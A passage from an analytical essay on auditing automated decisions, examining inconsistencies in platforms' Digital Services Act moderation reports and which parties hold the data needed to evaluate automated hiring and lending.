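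Other figures raise doubts about how the platforms did the calculation. Given Snapchat's precision and recall, its accuracy must be at least about 90% if all three figures describe the same decisions, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different countries or used a different sample for each figure. YouTube reported recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and the wide gap between that and its figure for user content suggests that the two don't measure the same thing. The reports therefore can't be used to rank the platforms.

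The figures by language are even less complete. Platforms are supposed to report them for all 24 official EU languages, which would help to test whether automated systems do worse in less widely spoken ones. According to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

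Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms' reports often disagree with the public database of individual moderation decisions, although the European Commission says the new templates make it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Outsiders can't reliably establish from these records how much moderation is automated, let alone whether the automated part is worse.

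Even consistent reports would leave out the most important comparison, between automated systems and human moderators, because platforms are required to publish error rates only for the automated systems. The largest platforms first published these rates in 2023, long after they had automated much of their work, and reports from before the common templates used incompatible formats. Future figures will be more useful. Platforms also have to report how many moderators they employ by language, so researchers could check whether precision or recall falls in languages that lose moderators.

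### Who holds the rest

The public database describes each moderation decision but doesn't link it to the post, which the platform holds, so independent experts can't use the database to draw a sample of posts and judge them again. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request further data, though Trujillo and colleagues cite work that found substantial barriers to using that right.

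Employers and the companies that sell them hiring software each hold part of the evidence. The study of pymetrics included the software's recommendations but not the employers' decisions, and each employer saw only its own applicants. Researchers would need both sets of records, along with logs of which applications a person opened, to count how many people were rejected without review and how many of those were rejected everywhere they applied.

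Lenders hold the applications and repayment records, and only they can approve a random sample of refused applicants. Credit agencies' records are a partial substitute, because refused applicants may borrow elsewhere. Karlan and Zinman obtained credit reports for both of their groups 15 to 27 months after the experiment began, and found that those chosen for approval were more likely to have a credit score and that their scores were no worse. A later loan is an imperfect guide because another lender may have offered a different amount or interest rate. Where privacy law stops a lender from keeping information about the people it refuses, as at the Chinese company, the lender would have to draw its sample before deleting the files.
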